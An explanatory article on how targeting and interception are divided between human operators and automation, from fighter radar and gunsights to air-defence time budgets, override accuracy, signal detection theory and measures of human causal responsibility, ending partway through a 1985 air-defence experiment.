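# Human and automated control of targeting and interception, in simulated combat and in real weapons

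## What can be automated between detecting a target and firing at it

An engagement is the sequence of actions from detecting a target to firing at it and checking the result. An interception is an engagement that aims to destroy or stop an incoming aircraft, missile or drone before it arrives. People once did nearly all of this by eye and hand. Now radars detect aircraft too far away to see, computers calculate where to point a gun, and some missiles steer themselves to their targets. Fire control is the engineering term for the sensors, calculations and commands used to aim and release a weapon.

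Machines can do some part of almost every step, so somebody has to decide which steps a person keeps. Weapon designers face that choice, as do designers of flight simulators and combat games, who can give the player a realistic radar to operate or a single button to press. One question is when a simulator should keep manual targeting, in which a person selects the target and gives the command to fire, even if the machine helps with aiming. The other is when a person should have to approve a real weapon's fire, or be able to stop it.

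### A missile shot

Houck, Whitaker and Kendall (1993), in *An Information Processing Classification of Beyond-Visual-Range Air Intercepts*, analysed one simulated mission with the help of a retired fighter pilot and six serving instructors. Two American F-15C fighters defend a point on the ground against two MiG-27 bombers and four escorting fighters. The attackers start 60 to 80 nautical miles from that point, and once the F-15Cs turn towards them, the two sides close at about 20 miles a minute.

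Detection usually begins with a controller, on the ground or in a radar aircraft, who tells the pilots roughly where the enemy is. Each pilot then searches his share of the sky with his own radar, choosing its mode and the band of height and bearing that it sweeps. To track a formation, he locks the radar onto it, which gives him its height, closing speed and direction. The flat display shows bearing and range, with a few figures beside them, so the pilots have to build the three-dimensional picture in their heads and agree on it by radio. If the leader has a target dead ahead at 20,000 feet and his wingman has one at the same height off to one side, the leader must work out whether they are looking at one aircraft or two.

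Equipment also helps with identification. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but silence can come from an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a broken transponder. Other electronic aids suggest the type of aircraft. The pilot weighs all this against what he has already seen, and the evidence can change. For example, a low speed reading suggests a bomber, but a higher one a little later suggests a fighter. Houck and colleagues warn that people find it hard to give up the first explanation that the evidence supported.

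The flight leader chooses which formation to attack. He follows priorities from the mission plan, such as attacking bombers first and as far from the defended point as possible. Each pilot then targets one aircraft in the formation, and they must avoid both shooting at the same one. The choice of weapon depends mostly on range. Each F-15C carries four AIM-7M missiles, four heat-seeking AIM-9Ms for shorter distances, and a gun. The AIM-7M homes on the fighter's radar energy reflected off the target.

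For a long-range shot, the pilot flies into the launch envelope, the region from which the missile can reach its target, and fires. Heatblur's *Air to Air Radar Operation*, the manual for a simulated F-4 Phantom, describes marks on the radar screen that show the envelope, so the pilot does not have to calculate it, and a dot that shows him where to steer. After launch the AIM-7M steers itself, but only while the pilot holds the radar lock. If he has to turn away from an enemy missile, he gives up his own. Holding the lock keeps him pointed roughly at the aircraft shooting at him, but he can also abandon the shot after firing by breaking the lock. While the missile is in flight, he watches the radar to judge whether the target's turns will defeat it and whether to fire again. His own turns make this harder to judge because they move the same symbol on the screen as the target's turns do.

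### A gun attack, and what "manual" already contains

A gun attack seems like the most manual act in air combat. It is difficult because the pilot has to lead the target, aiming at where it will be when the bullets arrive. Bullets from an F-16 take about a second to cover 2,000 feet. In that second, an aircraft crossing at 600 feet per second moves 600 feet, and a 5 g turn shifts it by about another 80 feet (half the acceleration times the square of the time).

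The newest gunsight in the U.S. Air Force's *F-16 Combat Aircraft Fundamentals* (1996), a handbook for pilots, has five levels of help:

- Level I, for use when the display or the system fails, is a cross that shows where the barrels point.
- Level II needs no radar lock. The computer draws a funnel on the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that carries flight and aiming symbols. The pilot has entered the enemy's wingspan, and where the wings just fill the funnel the lead is about right, out to some 1,500 feet.
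- Level III begins when the radar locks on and measures range. A mark now shows the maximum range for firing, which is the distance a bullet covers in 1.5 seconds.
- Level IV adds the target's velocity.
- Level V, several seconds after lock-on, adds its acceleration, and a small aiming dot, the pipper, appears in the funnel once the target is in range.

Knowing the range alone makes aim much more accurate. An older sight on the same aircraft, working without a lock, has to assume a range. If it assumes 700 feet and the target is at 2,000 feet, the bullets pass 41 feet too far back. A setting of 1,500 feet reduces the miss to 18 feet.

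More automation is not always better. When the radar locks on, the older sight's pipper jumps away while the calculation settles, so a lock just before firing can make the pilot lose his shot. The U.S. Air Force therefore suggests a radar setting that prevents locks at short range. The Level V pipper is accurate only against a target on a steady path. Radar measures range and velocity quickly and well but lags on acceleration. The recommended technique therefore uses the radar for range and velocity, which pilots judge badly, and the pilot's eye for the enemy's turn, which he sees as soon as it starts. The pilot then sweeps the burst along the target to cover the remaining uncertainty.

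All five levels count as manual targeting, because the pilot selects the target and pulls the trigger. US Navy trainees learn a similar mix of manual and computed steps. In Navy Flight Manuals' *Tactical Formation*, the pipper marks a computed impact point, while the pilot estimates range by comparing the enemy's wings with a circle. Consumer simulators also reproduce these differences. Chuck's Guides' *DCS Guide* to the F-16 has separate lessons for the gun at Level II without radar and at Level V with it. A designer who promises "manual targeting" therefore still has to specify which steps are manual. A player with only the gun cross must work out how far ahead of the target to aim, while a player with the Level V pipper must fly the aircraft well enough to put the pipper on the target.

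### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control of real weapons focus on the moment of firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and no person can intervene in time.

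These terms describe ways of using a weapon, and the same weapon can move from one to another in a moment. The standard example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons, explained to Schneider that an operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch the gun to an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. If missiles arrive faster than the operator can react, nobody controls the gun, even if it is nominally under supervision. Patriot, the American ground-based air-defence system, also has an automatic mode.

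Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want writers to use the "in the loop" metaphor far more sparingly. They trace it to engineering diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back to motors, with a person somewhere on the circuit. But someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives information, so the phrase can make a spectator sound like a controller. Their criticism is about decision-support software, where they find no such circuit, and it applies less to a gun mount, which has one. They would instead ask what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect, and these questions suit weapons well.

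### Stages and levels

A finer description has been available for decades. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation, in order, according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance, which its inventors had never meant it to do. In its familiar form it runs as follows:

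1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It selects and acts without regard to the person.

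Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, did set out to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level. The scale's wording fits decisions better than it fits sensing, so any placement in the first two stages is loose. With that allowance, the fighter examples and the ship's gun compare like this:

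| Stage | F-15C firing an AIM-7M | F-16 gun with full radar lock | Ship's gun in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar senses and tracks; pilot directs the search | Radar tracks; pilot watches the target too | Machine searches and tracks |
| Analysing it | Computer gives closing speed and launch range; pilots identify the target and build the picture | Computer works out the lead; pilot judges turns | Machine classes a track as a threat |
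| Selecting a decision | Pilot (level 1) | Pilot (level 1) | Machine, while an operator can stop it (level 6 or 7) |
| Carrying it out | Pilot launches and holds the lock; missile steers | Pilot flies, aims and pulls the trigger | Machine aims and fires |

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5 or lower at the decision stage. Level 6 fully fits the term "human on the loop". Level 7 fits it less well, because the person learns of a shot only after it is fired and can stop only the next one.

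A person and a computer can share the work behind a single button press. When an F-16 pilot bombs a target that lies below the view of his display, he approves the attack by holding down the release button, and the computer picks the instant at which the bombs fall, usually within a second. Few people would mind a computer choosing the timing, but it is more troubling when the computer has done the analysis. An operator who approves each shot at level 5, but sees only a symbol that the computer has already labelled hostile, may be approving the computer's mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Here, the operator's job has changed from identifying aircraft to checking a label, often with little to check it against.

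### Four kinds of simulation

Much of the evidence on how best to divide the work between people and machines comes from simulations, because nobody can try every division in a war. The simulations differ greatly in what can be learned from them.

In a quick game mission, the radar may acquire targets automatically, leaving the player to do little more than press the fire button. In a detailed consumer simulator, the player has to carry out the full radar procedure. Either kind of game can show whether people learn a set of controls and enjoy using them. Both are weak evidence of a real weapon's performance, because designers often have to guess at secret figures and may adjust the known ones to make the fight fair.

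Training simulators put qualified crews in front of realistic displays, with real procedures and teammates. They can reveal where a trained pilot runs short of attention or misreads a screen, but not how the pilot behaves when a wrong shot kills someone. It is also easy to overrate simulators because their users like them. F-15C pilots had given multi-aircraft simulators favourable reviews, but Houck and colleagues still wanted objective measures of performance, so they analysed the mission.

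In laboratory tasks, researchers reduce the engagement to a few symbols and rules and change one thing at a time, such as whether the computer or the operator makes the final decision. This is the best way to find out whether the change caused the difference in results, but it makes the tasks less realistic. The volunteers are often students, and they may face more hostile targets in an hour than a real crew faces in a year.

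Computer-only combat models run an engagement thousands of times from stated assumptions about detection ranges, hit probabilities and delays. They are good for working out, for example, how many missiles get through if each shot takes ten seconds instead of five. If the modeller represents the human operator only as a ten-second delay, the results can't show how operators affect the engagement in any other way. A contest between a human pilot and a piloting program falls between these types, and its value depends on the information and physical limits the organisers gave each side.

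### Why "autonomous weapon" is hard to define

Public debate seldom considers each stage separately. It focuses on the phrase "autonomous weapon", which has no agreed definition, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Horowitz makes the same complaint about "fully autonomous weapons". Each obvious definition includes the wrong things.

If an autonomous weapon is one that nobody can control after launch, the fire-and-forget missiles of the 1980s qualify. In Horowitz's example, a pilot launches a missile at a place where the pilot believes there is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, and nobody can intervene if that radar is on the roof of a school. The same definition would also cover an artillery shell, which cannot be recalled but does not select a target.

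If the test is instead whether the machine selects the target, the word "selects" is too imprecise to settle the question. The pilot chose a radar that he believed was there, and the seeker then selected a radar that it detected, which is usually the same one. The two choices are further apart with a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area comparing what its camera sees with stored images of a certain type of tank. A person chose the type of target and the place, but no person has seen the particular tank before the drone hits it. Where one draws the line between these two weapons depends largely on how much area, time and uncertainty one will accept between the human choice and the explosion.

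A third test, whether the weapon uses artificial intelligence, is even less reliable. Phalanx runs on what Horowitz calls essentially deterministic algorithms, yet in automatic mode it can fire without anyone approving the shot. Some Ukrainian attack drones use trained image recognition, but a person flies them for nearly the whole flight, and the software takes over only if jamming cuts the link in roughly the last kilometre. Horowitz classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous and systems such as Phalanx as autonomous. This is defensible, because a person chose the missile's target but may never have looked at the gun's. The terms are still misleading to a newcomer, because a sailor can switch the gun off but nobody can call the missile back.

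Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should name the type of system they mean. They distinguish decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions for a person to accept or reject, from "last-mile" targeting of the kind used in Ukraine and from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. An objection to one type may not apply to another. For example, a ban on weapons that fire by themselves would not stop tired officers from approving a list of targets without reading it.

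## How time, workload and error rates limit what a human can add

Requiring a person to approve each shot helps only if that person has time to look at the target and a fair chance of noticing the machine's mistakes. Rough arithmetic is enough to show when either condition fails.

### The time budget

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until the missile comes over the horizon, because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the sea curves away beneath them. The greatest distance at which the radar can pick it up is

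d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres.

The horizon is about √(2Rh) away from a height h above a sphere of radius R. When the radar first has a clear line to the missile, that line just touches the sea, so its length is the sum of the horizon distances for the radar and the missile. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using an Earth radius one third larger than the real one. With the real radius taken as 6,371 km, as in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar*, each horizon distance in kilometres is 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* uses a coefficient of 1.23 for nautical miles and feet, which is almost the same after conversion.

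In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying at an altitude of 5 m when it is about 27.6 km away. The ship needs 10 seconds to establish a track. Its interceptor averages 600 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the missile to fly from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
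| Less time to establish a track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less time for the interceptor to fly 5 km | 8.3 s | 8.3 s |
| Left for the decision | about 57 s | about 7 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to about an eighth of what it was, because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take the same time. At a little over 1,200 m/s, no time is left for a decision.

Earlier detection helps more than faster processing. Halving the tracking time gains five seconds. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 m adds 7.6 km of warning, which gives the crew about 25 more seconds against the slow missile and 8 against the fast one. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 m could detect the same missile from about 235 km. If the ship could fire on the aircraft's track, its crew would have nearly four minutes to decide, even against the fast missile. The ship could also let the missile come within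 3 km before hitting it. This would gain five to six seconds against the fast missile but leave less room for a second shot.

### The approval queue

If each approval takes eight seconds and several slow missiles cross the horizon together, one operator can approve intercepting seven of them in the 57 seconds available. A fast missile leaves less than eight seconds, so the operator cannot approve even one interception in time.

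Eight seconds per object is a plausible figure, though it comes from helicopter targeting rather than air defence. In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, De Maio and Becker (1994) had twelve US Army helicopter pilots search for ground vehicles in a simulator, sometimes by hand and sometimes with software that detected possible targets. The pilots looked at an infrared picture of each object, accepted or rejected it, and labelled the ones they accepted, which took 7.9 seconds per object on average. The vehicles were parked and stood out sharply from the background, and nobody was about to fire. An air-defence operator who only glances at a symbol could be quicker, while one who tries to call an unidentified aircraft by radio will take much longer.

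When missiles arrive in a stream, an operator can keep up only if the arrival rate does not exceed the service rate, the number of approvals he can complete in a given time. At eight seconds each, he can complete 7.5 a minute. If a slow missile appears every six seconds, or ten a minute, he falls two seconds further behind with each one. The twenty-sixth, which appears two and a half minutes into the attack, is the first whose approval comes too late. A short exercise could therefore give the impression that the operator was keeping up.

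Irregular arrivals cause delays even when the operator is fast enough on average. Let ρ be the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If missiles arrive at random and every approval takes exactly eight seconds, then by standard queueing theory the average wait before the operator reaches a track is 8ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) seconds, once the queue has settled. At six missiles a minute, the wait is 16 seconds. At seven a minute it is 56 seconds, nearly all the time available against a slow missile, even though the operator can approve 7.5 a minute.

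Adding operators increases the number of approvals per minute but does not make any single approval faster. Two operators could approve interception of fourteen simultaneous slow missiles, provided they divided the tracks between them without confusion. Ten operators still could not approve interception of one fast missile in the seven seconds available. Better displays might help with fast missiles, since an approval that took four seconds would fit within that time.

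An operator can also approve targets as a group. He might spend eight seconds approving fire at everything approaching from one direction above a certain speed, and that one decision would cover twenty slow missiles as easily as two. It would also cover any friendly aircraft among them. Group approval comes too late against the fast missile unless the operator gives it before the missile appears. He is then approving the ship's fire at whatever meets certain conditions over the next few minutes, without having seen any of it.

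Giving the operator a veto instead of requiring his approval does not save time either, since he still has to look at each track before he can object. If he runs out of time before reaching the eighth slow missile, it goes unopposed when the weapon needs his approval (a human in the loop), but when he has only a veto (a human on the loop), the weapon fires at the eighth track without anyone having checked it.

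Automation can also give the pilot more objects to check. De Maio and Becker compared software that used an infrared sensor alone with software that combined infrared and radar. When both were set to find 90% of real targets, the infrared software produced about 20 false alarms per scan and the combined software four to five. With 14 real vehicles in the scene, the pilot therefore had about 32 objects to check with infrared alone and 17 with the combined sensors. Rejecting a false alarm was quicker than accepting and labelling a target, so the average time per object fell as false alarms increased, but the whole job took longer. Pilots finished about 50 seconds sooner with the combined sensors than with infrared alone, which was no faster than searching by hand.

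Both automatic systems shortened the time the helicopter spent in view of the enemy. When the pilot searched by hand, it was exposed for 258 seconds on average. With the software, it rose, scanned and dropped back behind cover in about a minute or less, and the pilot did most of his checking from cover. A ship's crew cannot postpone checking when missiles are already on the way.

### What an override does to accuracy

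Even an operator with plenty of time may make the results worse. In an override arrangement, the computer decides every case and the operator may reverse it. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and s the share of its right answers that he spoils. The override changes overall accuracy by

e·c − (1 − e)·s

An operator who corrects 40% of a machine's errors but spoils 5% of its right answers improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than about 11% of the time. If the machine is wrong on 200 of 1,000 tracks, the operator corrects 80 and spoils 40, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If it is wrong on only 100, the operator corrects 40 and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. The break-even error rate is s/(c + s), where c is the share of errors corrected and s is the share of right answers spoiled.

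The operator is no worse in the second case, but the machine is better, so he has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that he might wrongly override. A commander who counted only the 40 rescues would think the override was working well.

Automation bias, in which the operator follows a machine's wrong advice or fails to act because it gave no alert, lowers c. Algorithm aversion, in which the operator rejects correct advice, raises s. Experiments have measured both, and neither rate is a fixed property of a person. The display also affects c, which is close to zero for anything the machine leaves off the screen. De Maio and Becker's pilots missed only 42 of 3,095 real targets, but more than half of those missed with the automatic systems had never appeared in front of the pilot.

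By the same formula, this operator is more useful if he reviews only the tracks that the machine marks as doubtful. Suppose the machine errs on 100 tracks in 1,000 and marks 200 as doubtful, including 80 of its errors. The operator then corrects 32 errors and spoils 6 right answers, which raises accuracy to 92.6%, and he has a fifth as many tracks to check. In this arrangement, called screening, the computer decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the operator. Experimenters were testing ways of dividing air-defence work between operators and computers as early as 1985. Screening depends on the machine marking the right tracks as doubtful, and because nobody checks the clear cases, the 20 errors among them remain. The calculation also assumes that the operator is as good at doubtful cases as at clear ones, which is optimistic.

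### Shooting a friend and missing an attacker

Counting errors equally makes little sense in air defence, because shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an attacker through have different consequences. A human veto reduces the risk of the first error but increases the risk of the second.

Suppose the machine proposes to fire at 1,000 tracks, of which 100 are friendly. The same operator vetoes 40 of the shots at friends and 45 of the shots at attackers. He makes five more errors than he prevents, but the veto is still worth having if shooting a friend is more than 1.125 times as bad as missing an attacker. In general, shooting a friend has to be more than (1 − e)s/(e·c) times as bad, where e is now the share of proposed shots that are wrong. If only 2% of them are wrong, it has to be about six times as bad.

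Whether missing a threat is worse than shooting at the wrong target depends on the situation. A missile that gets through to a crowded warship may kill far more people than the loss of one friendly fighter, but an airliner shot down by mistake may carry more people than the warship. Someone has to make these comparisons before combat starts, because an operator with seven seconds to decide won't be able to.

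### Sensitivity and threshold

Engineers can make a system more cautious by adjusting the machine, so caution alone is not a reason to add a person. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates caution from the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

In its simplest form, the detector reduces each track to a single number, such as a score for how much it resembles an attacker. The scores of attackers and harmless tracks form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the detector does no better than chance. The detector calls a track hostile if its score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the balance between missed attackers and false alarms but doesn't change the overlap.

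A detector with a sensitivity of 2.3 and a neutral threshold catches about 87% of attackers and flags 13% of harmless tracks. With a much lower threshold, the same detector catches 99.6% of attackers and flags 65% of harmless tracks.

The best threshold depends on how common attackers are and on what the errors cost. Theorists express it as a likelihood ratio, β: how many times likelier a score must be to come from an attacker than from a harmless track before the detector should call it hostile. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best value is

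β = ((1 − P)/P) × (cost of a wrong shot / cost of a missed attacker)

where P is the share of tracks that are attackers. If half the tracks are attackers and a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a miss, β should be 10. At a sensitivity of 2.3, the system would then fire at 1.6% of harmless tracks, but also at only 56% of attackers. Neither a machine nor a person can avoid this bargain without better information.

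The share of attackers also affects how reliable a hostile label is. With the detector at its neutral setting, about 14 in every 15 hostile labels are wrong in a quiet sky where one track in 100 is an attacker. During a raid in which nine tracks in ten are attackers, fewer than 2% are wrong. The operator from the earlier example would be very useful in the quiet sky. During the raid, his veto would help only if shooting a friend were at least about eight times as bad as missing an attacker. This favours requiring approval in peacetime and relaxing the requirement under attack, for reasons separate from the shortage of time.

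A veto should therefore be compared with the same machine set to a higher threshold, as well as with the machine as it stands. In this example, raising the detector's threshold enough to block 40% of its wrong shots would also block about 8% of its right ones. The operator blocked the same share of wrong shots but only 5% of right ones, so he was adding information. If he had blocked 10% of the right ones, raising the threshold would have been better, and it would have taken no time during the attack.

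How much information can he add? Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best performance of a person whose machine gives only a yes or a no. They found that the greatest combined sensitivity is close to

√(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ)

where d′ₕ is the person's sensitivity and d′ₐ the machine's. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, the exact calculation gives only 2.06. In a task with equal numbers of targets and non-targets and equal costs, the machine alone would be right about 84% of the time and the person alone 69%. Together they would gain less than one percentage point, even if the person used the machine's answers perfectly.

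Part of the possible gain disappears because the machine reports only yes or no. If it passed on its full score, the upper limit would be √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ²), or 1.41 for the two equal detectors and 2.24 for the unequal pair. This is a reason to show the operator how strong the evidence is, rather than only a "hostile" symbol.

To gain anything, the person must also give the machine's answer the right weight. In signal detection terms, they should accept weaker evidence of their own when the machine's answer is yes and demand stronger evidence when it is no. The more accurate the machine, the further apart these two thresholds should be. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that when person and machine differ greatly in sensitivity, small errors in this weighting can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two would alone. In the earlier experiments they review, people usually adjusted too little,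 giving good aids too little weight and still paying attention to worthless ones.

### How much of the outcome the person determines

An operator can approve every shot and still have almost no influence on which shots the weapon fires. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure this influence, which they call causal responsibility to distinguish it from assigned duties and from legal or moral blame.

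Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If Z is whether the weapon fires and Y is the machine's classification, the person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about whether the operator will fire that remains once the machine's output is known. An operator who always follows the machine has a share of zero, and one whose choices are unrelated to its output has a share of one.

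Suppose the machine calls half the tracks hostile and the operator accepts 90% of its answers of either kind. Knowing the machine's answer then reduces the uncertainty about his decision from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so his share is 47%. If he accepts 99%, his share is only 8%, even though he formally makes every decision.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon with a perfectly rational operator who wants the same results as the weapon's designers. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share fell below 20%. When the two were equally sensitive, it ranged from about 40% to 80%, with the higher values where both were poor. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop versions of the weapon gave the same share, because the operator made the final decision in both. But their model ignores time. When the queue is too long for the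 operator to reach every track, the human-in-the-loop version holds fire on the remaining tracks, while the human-on-the-loop version can engage them without review.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares real people with the rational operator in an experiment on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played factory inspectors, deciding from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, which let the researchers control how hard the task was. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. Each student did 100 trials with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one, and the researchers scored the second half of each set.

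| Person's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Best possible combined sensitivity | Combined sensitivity achieved | Person's optimal share | Person's measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a human to check a good machine. The students should have determined only 12% of the outcome and left the rest to the light, but they determined 46%. Together with the machine they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles. Yet they rated the strong machine well above the weak one, so they had noticed that it was good. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability.

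The last row is more encouraging, because people and machines that were equally good did better together than either could have done alone, though not as well as they might have. Students judging rectangles differ greatly from trained crews, but such a simple task makes it easy to see where accuracy was lost.

A larger share for the person does not mean a better decision. An operator who tossed a coin for every track would have a 100% share. If the person and the machine both identified every track correctly, the person's share would be zero, however carefully he had looked. The measure is most useful for showing that an operator's role is nominal, since it is hard to argue that someone with a 3% share controls the weapon.

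The person's share can be high even when the machine is superior. If the designers weighed false alarms and misses very differently from the operator when they set its threshold, the operator has good reason to disagree with it more often to make up for the mismatch. For a person with a sensitivity of 1 and a machine with 2.3, Douer and Meyer calculate that the optimal share rises from 12% to 73% when the machine uses the very low threshold described earlier, at which it flags 65% of harmless items.

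All these shares are averages over many decisions, so they cannot show an inquiry how much an operator contributed to a particular accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for single events. The first compares what the operator should have believed given all the evidence with what he should have believed given only the machine's information or only his own. Suppose a track was at first equally likely to be hostile or friendly. The machine's evidence alone implies a 90% chance that it is hostile, and the operator's alone implies 40%. If the two sources are independent, he should put the chance at about 86%. That is close to the machine's figure, so he contributed little to the assessment. The second measures how reasonable his action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best action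 available on the evidence he had. An operator who fired on a friendly aircraft might therefore have acted reasonably on information that came almost wholly from the machine.

### When person and machine make the same mistakes

Much of this arithmetic assumes that, for a given type of target, the person's evidence and the machine's are independent. In practice the two often use the same radar track and the same missing transponder reply. Meyer and Kuchar warn that shared information lowers the possible benefit, so even the modest gains they estimate are probably too high.

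Suppose a machine is wrong on 100 tracks in 1,000 and an operator judging alone would be wrong on 200. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20 tracks. They disagree on 260, and the machine is wrong on 80 of those, or 31%. Now suppose they rely on the same misleading evidence and are both wrong on 80 tracks. They disagree on 140, and the machine is wrong on 20 of those, or 14%. Both the operator's agreement and his objections are then less likely to be right.

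Even if his errors are independent of the machine's, this operator would correct 80 errors and introduce 180 by overriding it whenever he disagrees. He should object only when his own evidence is strong, or when a wrong shot would be much worse than a missed attacker.

A second assumption is that c and s stay the same as the machine improves. Engineers tend to remove the easy errors first, which are the ones an operator is most likely to catch. If the operator with c = 0.4 and s = 0.05 could correct only 20% of the remaining errors, his break-even point would move from about 0.11 to 0.2. His overrides would then add more errors than they removed with any machine that was right more than 80% of the time. Haste could have a similar effect, since an operator with 30 tracks waiting will probably examine each one less carefully.

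In De Maio and Becker's simulation, whether pilots caught the software's errors depended on the kind of error. The pilots rejected most false alarms, and the software's verdict had little effect on them when the object looked nothing like a target. But the simulated software flagged rocks, dead trees and cows almost as readily as tanks, and a pilot looking at a clear picture can easily correct those mistakes. Most of the false alarms the pilots accepted were wrecked vehicles, which looked like real targets to them too. A human check is more promising when the operator has a different source of evidence, such as a camera image to compare with a radar track or a radio call to an aircraft that has not answered the IFF query.

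## Experiments that divide simulated air defence between operator and computer

In the mid-1980s the US Army planned to make its Hawk missile system, whose crews identified aircraft largely by hand, more like Patriot, whose computer could do most of that work. The Army Research Institute sponsored an experiment on how much of the work to give the computer. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) compared manual identification with two alternatives, override and screening.

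### The 1985 task

The 24 volunteers came from schools and universities in northern Virginia. Each sat in front of two screens. One showed a radar picture on which aircraft moved down from the top, and the other showed a table of data about them. An aircraft took about a minute to come within range, and until then the volunteer could type its number to change what would happen to it. Half the aircraft were hostile, and missiles were unlimited.

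The computer and the volunteer shared four cues. A friendly aircraft was more likely than a hostile one to fly inside a safe-passage corridor, to fly high, to give a friendly reply to the IFF query and to transmit on UHF radio. Each cue was correct 60% of the time, independently of the others.

Only the volunteer could use the fifth cue, the aircraft's position. The enemy airbase lay beyond the top left of the screen and the friendly one beyond the top right, and 76% of aircraft appeared on the same side as their own base. The instructions mentioned the bases but not how much position mattered, which volunteers had to learn from a practice run of 250 aircraft at the start of each session. They found out soon after each decision whether it was right, and earned six cents for every correct one.

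The three arrangements worked as follows:

- In the manual condition every aircraft appeared as "unknown", and the volunteer typed the numbers of those he wanted to shoot down.
- In the override condition the computer labelled every aircraft friendly or hostile, and typing a number reversed the label. When the four cues split two against two, the computer chose a label at random.
- In the screening condition the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of the four cues agreed. It marked the rest as unknown and left them to the volunteer, who could also reverse its labels.

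Every volunteer worked under all three arrangements, at a low load (six aircraft on the screen, with a new one every 11 seconds) and a high load (fifteen aircraft, with a new one every 4 seconds). Chinnis and colleagues varied the order and scored 200 decisions per volunteer for each combination of arrangement and load, 28,800 in all. They calculated the result for the computer alone.

### What the extra cue was worth

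With four equally good cues and equal penalties for both kinds of error, the computer can do no better than follow the majority. All four cues are right for 0.6⁴ = 12.96% of aircraft, exactly three for 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 = 34.56%, and exactly two for 6 × 0.6² × 0.4² = 34.56%. The computer is always correct when three or four cues are right, and correct half the time when two are right. Its best possible accuracy is therefore 12.96 + 34.56 + 17.28 = 64.8%.

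To combine the position cue with the others, the operator has to know how reliable each one is. An ordinary cue is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times likelier to point the right way than the wrong way. For position the ratio is 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2. Ratios for independent cues multiply, and ordinary cues that point opposite ways cancel. A three-to-one majority among the ordinary cues therefore has a ratio of 1.5² = 2.25, which is less than position's, while four cues in agreement have a ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. So the best rule is to follow position unless all four other cues contradict it.

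This rule gives the right answer when position and at least one of the other four cues are right, which happens for 0.76 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 74.1% of aircraft. It also gives the right answer when position is wrong but all four other cues are right, which adds 0.24 × 0.6⁴ = 3.1%, for a total of 77.2%.

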